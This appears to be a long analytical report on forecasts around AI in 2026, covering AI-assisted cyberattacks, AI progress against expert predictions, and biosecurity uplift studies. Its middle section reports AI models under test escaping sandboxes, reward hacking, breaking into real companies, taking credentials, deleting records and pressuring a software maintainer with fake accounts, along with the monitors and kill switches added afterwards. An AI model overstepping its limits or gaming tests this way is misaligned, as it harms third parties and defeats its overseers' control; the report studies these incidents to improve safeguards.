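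The claim has limits, however, because the NCSC is defending its own advice and can judge only the attacks that somebody noticed. It describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so it is less likely to have seen a quieter attacker using an unknown flaw. The one forgotten key is also much easier to identify after a breach than to find beforehand among everything else an organisation has to secure.

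AI also makes a given standard of security less effective. Suppose an organisation has 500 potential weak points and has secured 99% of them, leaving five open. An attacker with time to check 50 at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. An automated tool that checks all 500 will find all five. The organisation's security practice is as good as before, but an attacker using such a tool is almost certain to breach it.

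IAPS cites data showing that, among flaws attackers are known to have exploited, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. An organisation that updates its software once a month waits 15 days on average to install a fix, which would often have been soon enough at the 2025 average but would almost always be too late at the 2026 one.

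The NCSC's advice has since become more demanding, and few organisations would call it ordinary practice. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours.

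### Why known fixes go undone

Installing a patch can be more disruptive than it appears, particularly where computers run physical equipment, because a hospital or water company may have to shut something down to update it. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations with such equipment, of which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. In the survey, 48% named a lack of staff or expertise as an obstacle and 47% named the risk of downtime. Some of the equipment is so old that its makers no longer issue patches.

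The organisation that pays for a security fix bears only part of the loss if it does nothing and is attacked. Suppose a patch would cost a water company $200,000 in downtime and prevent 80% of the damage from an attack that has a 1% chance of happening. The attack would cost the company $5 million and its customers another $45 million. The patch would save $400,000 on average, twice its cost, but only $40,000 of that would go to the company, so the company would lose money by installing it. If AI raised the chance of an attack to 5%, the company would break even on the patch, but by then it might have years of postponed updates to install.

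Open-source maintainers have even less reason to be quick. Companies around the world depend on their work, but most maintainers lack the resources to search for flaws, and several asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised $100 million in credits for using its model. The credits help people find flaws, but patching them had become harder than finding them.

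Public agencies do not control their own budgets. The NCSC's annual review in November blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed (*Cyber chief*, 2026). It called for urgent investment, especially among operators of critical infrastructure (Woollacott, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, 2026). In the United States, the two public databases that organisations use to track vulnerabilities have both had funding and operational problems, according to the think tank IAPS. It also wants the government to restore funding for a centre that helps state and local authorities with cybersecurity.

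### What was foreseen and what was not

Forecasters correctly predicted the kind of harm but were less certain about when it would come. The table scores each forecast on how easy it was to check and how it had fared by early December 2026.

| Forecast | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: cheaper and more numerous attacks | Low, with no date or probability | Right about the direction |
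| NCSC, January 2024: more attacks within two years, by familiar methods | High | Right about the methods, but the sharp rise came eight months after the period ended |
| NCSC, May 2025: more frequent attacks by 2027, full automation of advanced ones unlikely | High | Right about the rise, probably too cautious about automation |
| Graham, April 2026: rivals match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months | Medium, with no agreed measure of a match | Plausible, and the window is still open |
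| Stamos, April 2026: open models catch up at finding bugs in about six months | Medium | Attacks rose on time, but through known weaknesses |
| IAPS, spring 2026: adversaries at Mythos Preview's level by November | Medium | Unproven, since the attacks seen did not need that level |

The NCSC's forecast was weakest on automation, where it judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of a spying operation. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That test was only a simulation, and the autumn attacks exploited simple weaknesses, so they may not count as advanced. "Unlikely" also meant a probability of around 30%, so one such attack would not necessarily prove the forecast wrong. But an organisation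 that delayed its preparations because of the forecast would have been badly prepared.

The spring estimates were nearly right about the month of the surge, but nobody has confirmed that it happened for the predicted reason. Stamos expected gangs to use AI to discover new flaws, whereas the NCSC saw them use it to exploit old ones, which calls for different safeguards. Project Glasswing was a sensible response to the threat of new flaws and may have prevented some attacks, but it could do little for an organisation that had left a key exposed or had not installed last year's patches.

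The surge in attacks on those known weaknesses was mainly a failure of response. The forecasts were specific, public and credible, and the recommended precautions were worth taking even without AI. Predicting the month more accurately would have changed little. However, the answers to the five questions differ between victims. A large company that ignored cheap fixes failed to respond, while a small hospital without the staff or money to make them had no worthwhile action available. Whoever set the hospital's budget after hearing the same warnings was responsible for that failure.

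Not anticipating the scale of the jump in April was closer to a failure of foresight than of response. Nobody had published a forecast that a single model would find thousands of serious flaws in the spring of 2026, and the volunteers who had to fix them had no time to prepare. Anthropic knew earlier, but its early warning went mostly to large companies. Manufacturers of the industrial control equipment that power grids and water plants rely on, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, were not among the launch partners. The NCSC now expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by late 2028. Operators who patch once a quarter have about eight chances to install updates before then, and replacing equipment that no longer receives patches may take longer than the time left.

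## AI models that entered real systems during tests in 2026

Earlier in 2026, before that autumn's AI-assisted attacks, AI models broke into real companies' systems while taking hacking tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those companies. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs before release. In a typical test, the model has to break into a mock computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to measure the most it can do. They rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems.

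### Who was affected

The largest break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had got stuck on a difficult hacking test, escaped the sandbox and searched for the test's answers. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the models took limited private data and login details and gained full control of a server. An unreleased research model did most of this. The models also entered four accounts on other online services, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

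The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of July, describes the first three incidents it reported. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which dated from January. All four happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

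| Model under test | Who was affected | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with a name like the fictional target's | Took login details and several hundred rows of data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software | Used a security company's login details to reach a database |
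| Unreleased research model | A company unconnected with the test | Broke into an application, then stopped on recognising that it was real |

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute found no resulting harm. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had reached a real organisation during a test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls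 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What developers already knew

OpenAI had described a small version of the problem in September 2024, in its *o1 System Card*, the safety report it published with that model. In one hacking test, the target computer had failed to start. The model searched the network, found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the machine running the test, and used that access to get the answer. It never left OpenAI's systems, but the circumstances were much like those of 2026, in that the task was impossible as set up and somebody had accidentally left a way around it.

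This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI points to an example from about a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same points instead of finishing the race. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it was testing in February 2025, was prone to reward hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

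Reports from 2026 described behaviour closer to what happened. Anthropic's system cards had described reckless conduct by Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April, including searches for users' login details. Fortune (2026) adds that a Mythos model had escaped a sandbox during safety testing and used the internet to email a researcher. In the week it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a model that, when it met a restriction, "often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox". According to Fortune, this was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published the description too late to warn anyone else, but its own staff had seen the behaviour.

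OpenAI also had a much more specific warning. On 26 May an agent in training got onto the internet without permission, and before the end of the month an internal team had noticed unauthorised access and agents leaving messages for one another. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how significant the May findings were. OpenAI opened a security incident, closed one of the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

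Nobody had forecast the specific openings. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular realised that their test environment was online. But the general forecast that a model stuck on a test might look for a way round it had been on record for 22 months.

### Containment and conduct

Anthropic first explained its incidents mainly as an operational failure. It had told the models they were in a simulation, so they arguably had reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. By September it had withdrawn much of that defence. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing,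 and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

The later work also casts doubt on whether clearer instructions would solve the problem. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly said which systems were off limits. It then built a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Clearer instructions are still worth having, because Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

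OpenAI found fault with both its models and its tests. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had been giving problems that might have no solution to extremely persistent models with little training in when to stop. It already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

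Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos considers containment the more important part of the story. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that security basics three decades old still decide the outcome. Sophos has a commercial interest in this view, but the developers' own findings largely support it. A well-behaved model would have stopped even when it could reach a real system. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably does so, but developers do know how to check whether a test environment allows that access.

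### New rules and a second escape

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Before restarting them, it built a system that watches for attempts to leave the sandbox, blocks them and alerts a person. Outside partners must now confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed, check that the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. Anthropic also halted some of its riskier training for several weeks, but argued in August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

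OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. It required monitoring for all tests and training in which its stronger models could use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff had to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in its restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the alert counted as severe, that was about two hours longer than the August rule allowed. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's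 kill switch also failed.

OpenAI says the resulting pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company first stopped only the affected run, then halted training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted a flaw in its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead). The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

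In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that agents gathering information from American government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents found access keys at the Department of Education and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. They do not appear to have exposed any private data.

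Since the pause, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without a live internet connection, behind several independent barriers. It also uses its strongest models to look for ways through these barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new routes to the internet that the models found. A central tool called Control Room, announced on 9 November, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it.

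A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The rule on training is less settled. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing an advanced training run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

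### Operational error or foreseen hazard

One reasonable view is that the incidents were ordinary operational errors that nobody could have singled out in advance. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Earlier escapes had done no reported damage to outsiders, and a system card describes many kinds of odd behaviour that have no further consequences. Anthropic was also working on security. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it was worried about people stealing its models and about the growing number of agents its staff were using. On this view, a warning that models might misbehave in tests was one among many. The answer to the third of the five questions, whether the forecast was credible among competing forecasts, would then be no, and the incidents would be a failure of foresight.

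The case for calling these incidents a foreseen hazard is stronger. A forecast has to be specific enough to guide the choice of safeguards, and this one was. Someone who knows that a model may leave a test when it gets stuck can check the connection beforehand and watch the run, without knowing which flaw the model will find. The developers had written the warning themselves and had seen the behaviour in their own models, so people with authority knew of the risk and had little reason to doubt it. Anthropic accepts that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, and that its spring security drive overlooked tests, especially those run by partners.

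The bad runs were rare, which is another reason to monitor every run. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones, and even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

These were mainly failures of response, because neither company had made working containment a condition of running the tests. OpenAI's failure was more serious. Its team's observations in May did not reach the right leaders, which was a failure of communication, but the leaders who restarted the tests in July knew that agents had just disabled an internal service. They could have kept the tests paused for a few more days or run the monitor they already had.

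### What was affordable beforehand

Anthropic had its new safeguards in place and its internal hacking tests running again within six weeks. OpenAI introduced Control Room seven weeks after the September escape. The *o1 System Card* was almost two years old, so both companies had had enough time to prepare, and neither needed a scientific breakthrough to check a connection or stop a program centrally.

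How quickly a company adds safeguards after an incident is weaker evidence about their cost, because a company under public pressure will pay for things that were not worth buying before. OpenAI's wider monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs during development, and the pauses delayed its research. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing, including 1% on hacking tests, and monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Monitoring everything would cost $200 million, while monitoring only the tests would cost $2 million. If a break-in would do $20 million of harm and monitoring would prevent 80% of it, monitoring the tests is worth its cost once the chance of a break-in that year is above 12.5%. That harm alone could not justify monitoring everything, though doing so would also protect against much larger harms.

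Given what models had already done in tests, a developer in the spring of 2026 could hardly have put the chance below 12.5%. The incidents show that OpenAI should have monitored the hacking tests, where it had deliberately removed the other safeguards and asked the models to break into systems. They do not prove that it should have paused training or monitored all its work before July.

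## AI progress that came faster than forecasters expected

Developers had seen their models look for ways around a test well before the break-ins of 2026, but the speed at which the models improved was more surprising. From 2022 onwards, experts and experienced forecasters estimated the probability of AI advances and gave low odds to what then happened on several well-known measures.

### The tournament of 2022

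The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, which most had earned on geopolitical questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages and had incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

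By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual result on four measures of AI progress. Three were standard tests for language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

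| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns makes the four results together about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the difference, because the results all came from the same rapid improvement in language models and so weren't independent.

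Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so forecasters do not always underestimate technological progress.

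The gap between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts can change a decision. The $100 million safeguard in the first section was worth buying if the chance of harm was above 2.5%. If the harm was certain to follow once an AI could win Olympiad gold, an official who trusted the superforecasters' 2.3% would have rejected the safeguard, while one who trusted the experts' 8.6% would have bought it.

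### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of leading AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts made in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%.

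On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude followed with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, described in Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

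The solution was consistent with the panel's 60% forecast for one by 2040, but it came surprisingly early. If the 60% is spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, it comes to 4% a year, so a solution within the first year had a one-in-25 chance. An expert who expected progress to speed up would have assigned even less of the probability to that year.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were further out. Only days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2035. A month earlier, Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. As recently as July, the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the site's estimate lagged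 behind their current views. Some of these questions also attracted very few forecasters. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked about an AI that solves a Millennium Prize Problem by itself and has the proof published in a journal. Its median of December 2035 came from 17 forecasters.

People inside the companies did not expect it either. OpenAI had an unreleased model working on all six open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In Alpöge's own timeline, the advances behind the Riemann proof began on 6 October, six weeks before he finished, so nobody could have based a forecast on them in the summer. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Claude, which gave a 0.05%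 chance of a proof within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

Some people responded that the hypothesis must have been easier to prove than mathematicians thought, in which case the proof would reveal less about AI. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who works on AI risk. Soares accepted the point but added that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected.

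### New forecasts that soon fell behind

The panel's forecasts for particular tests went out of date even faster. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 2026 forecast amounted to about two, so solving three more problems was enough to reach the forecast for 2030.

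METR, a group that tests AI models, times how long skilled people need for various software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model before the survey opened, so the panel was partly predicting test results for a model that already existed.

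Respondents to the same survey rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, but the panel answered months before the two proofs. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2050. The panel defined this as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

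Specialists who expected faster progress also underestimated it. In January 2026 a METR researcher predicted a time horizon of 24 hours, at 50% success, by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and the researcher had raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to challenge the model.

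### Problems with the questions

Critics found two faults in a question from the panel's first survey. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would then choose each description as the closest match. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as though it were the probability of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not the probability of winning. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. The critics also objected that even the slow description included AI able to do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, which left no suitable answer for anyone who expected less progress than that.

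Neither fault affects the Millennium Prize question, which asked directly for the probability of an event happening by a set date. Even that question could have been more precise, because people can disagree about what counts as substantial help.

A later survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the survey left out important detail from the full report. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, admits in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a year earlier he had not thought AI was close.

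### Forecasts that came closer

Some forecasts of AI progress were about right. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for expecting very powerful AI soon, helped run a survey of predictions for 2025 and scored the results. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on tests of AI ability, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey covered only one year, which leaves less room for error than the tournament's three. Its participants also tended to expect fast progress, and their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

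Three AI Futures Project staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 forecasters. They did well with forecasts they had registered in advance, though the group named only staff who had agreed to be named. All three did worst on a question where they had predicted too much progress. Then in early 2026, even this group found AI coding agents improving faster than it had expected. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

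The leaders of AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, as Murphy and colleagues note, while most of the panel expected it later. Events in the autumn of 2026 made the leaders' dates look more reasonable, but their record on specific claims is poor. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September and judged only one correct, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The wrong ones included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and a site that collects the most attention-grabbing claims will include a disproportionate number of wrong ones.

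### Whom to trust

After a surprising event, it is easy to find someone who predicted it. If 400 people guessed at random on five yes-or-no questions, about a dozen would get all five right, and journalists would interview them. A fair test of whether one group was right all along has to take into account everything the group predicted and whether outsiders could have picked the group out beforehand.

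People who expected powerful AI soon do not clearly pass that test. In the 2025 survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Counting only their failures would be just as selective, since sceptics have also failed. In 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis.

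Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so their scores didn't help in deciding whose warnings about catastrophe to believe. The superforecasters had the best general record, but the experts did better on questions about AI. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Those formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

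A careful official in 2022 could still have done better than picking a favourite expert by taking the median of many forecasts, which improved accuracy considerably. Comparing that median with the trend would have been a useful check. On AI, the official could also have given experts more weight than generalists. Even so, these methods would not have produced 2026 as the date for the Riemann hypothesis.

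Judged by the five questions, not expecting the two proofs in 2026 was a failure of foresight. Some people had made bold predictions about AI, but nothing in their track records made this date credible. The earlier test results are a less clear case, because experts had given them about a one-in-four chance on average, which is high enough to justify modest precautions against whatever such models might make possible.

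### Planning for an early arrival

A safeguard due in 2030 leaves four years without protection if the dangerous ability it is meant to address arrives in 2026. Faster progress also leaves less time to react to early signs. Suppose a new rule takes two years to take effect. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, models can handle tasks about 11 times as long by then. If it doubles every four months, the tasks are 64 times as long, and the rule may no longer suit the models it covers.

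Planners therefore need more than the median date. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year to keep ready, and lacking it causes $100 million of harm in each year that the dangerous ability exists. Keeping it ready is worthwhile in any year when the chance that the ability has arrived is above 20%. The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive this century and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Together these give about a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, so a safeguard against harms from such a system should be ready by then, eleven years before the median date of 2050. If it takes four years to build, work has to start by 2035. If the harm were $1 billion a year, the threshold would fall to 2%, and work should start much sooner.

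### New rules for a conference

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules within a single submission season. Its organisers were worried about papers whose authors had used AI to solve an important problem without understanding it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that submissions to two related conferences had risen by 50% and 66% in a year. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027.

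Its programme committee of 99 researchers voted for several changes. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are now public and carry their authors' names. For each paper, an author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Authors may use AI if they disclose substantial use, and reviewers may use it too. The rules were public by 23 September, two weeks before OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved a known open problem.

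The committee could move quickly because it had authority over its own conference and the rules took little effort to adopt and were easy to reverse. It called the rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports most of them but worries that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose adviser publishes a lot, and that the videos could put people who are not native English speakers at a disadvantage.

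STOC's published list of submissions has 1,665 papers, slightly more than the top of the range the committee expected and about 17 per committee member. The limit of five papers per author could not have prevented this, since 333 people could submit that many without breaking it, though it may have stopped a few authors from submitting dozens. The video is probably the stronger check, because an author who does not understand a proof will struggle to explain it for 20 minutes.

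## Biological weapons, mistaken forecasts and early safeguards

Forecasters underestimated some AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons and overestimated others. AI matched leading virologists on a written test about five years before most experts expected, but it gave beginners in a laboratory far less help than forecasters predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in mid-2025 without knowing whether their models needed them. Over the same period, the American government was still working out how to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, an idea that dates from 2006.

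The main worry is that a chatbot could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. Making one takes both written knowledge, which chatbots have in abundance, and practical skill, which scientists usually learn in the laboratory. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge and disagree about how much the need for it protects against misuse.

### A virology test passed years early

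The largest survey of expert opinion on this risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The generalists gave similar answers. For an epidemic of 100,000 deaths, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to 1,200 deaths a year on average.

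Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then compared AI with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, only months after the survey. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the individual questions, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%.

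The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their leading models private and defend them against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's protections. The major economies would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

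### 153 beginners in a laboratory

A good score on a written test does not prove that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models provide that help. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

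The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had equipment and materials but no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of participants who would finish the core tasks.

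| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even for the group without AI, so they may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner. The superforecasters were the most accurate, although they had predicted AI progress less accurately than experts in the 2022 tournament. The groups were small, so the ranking is only suggestive.

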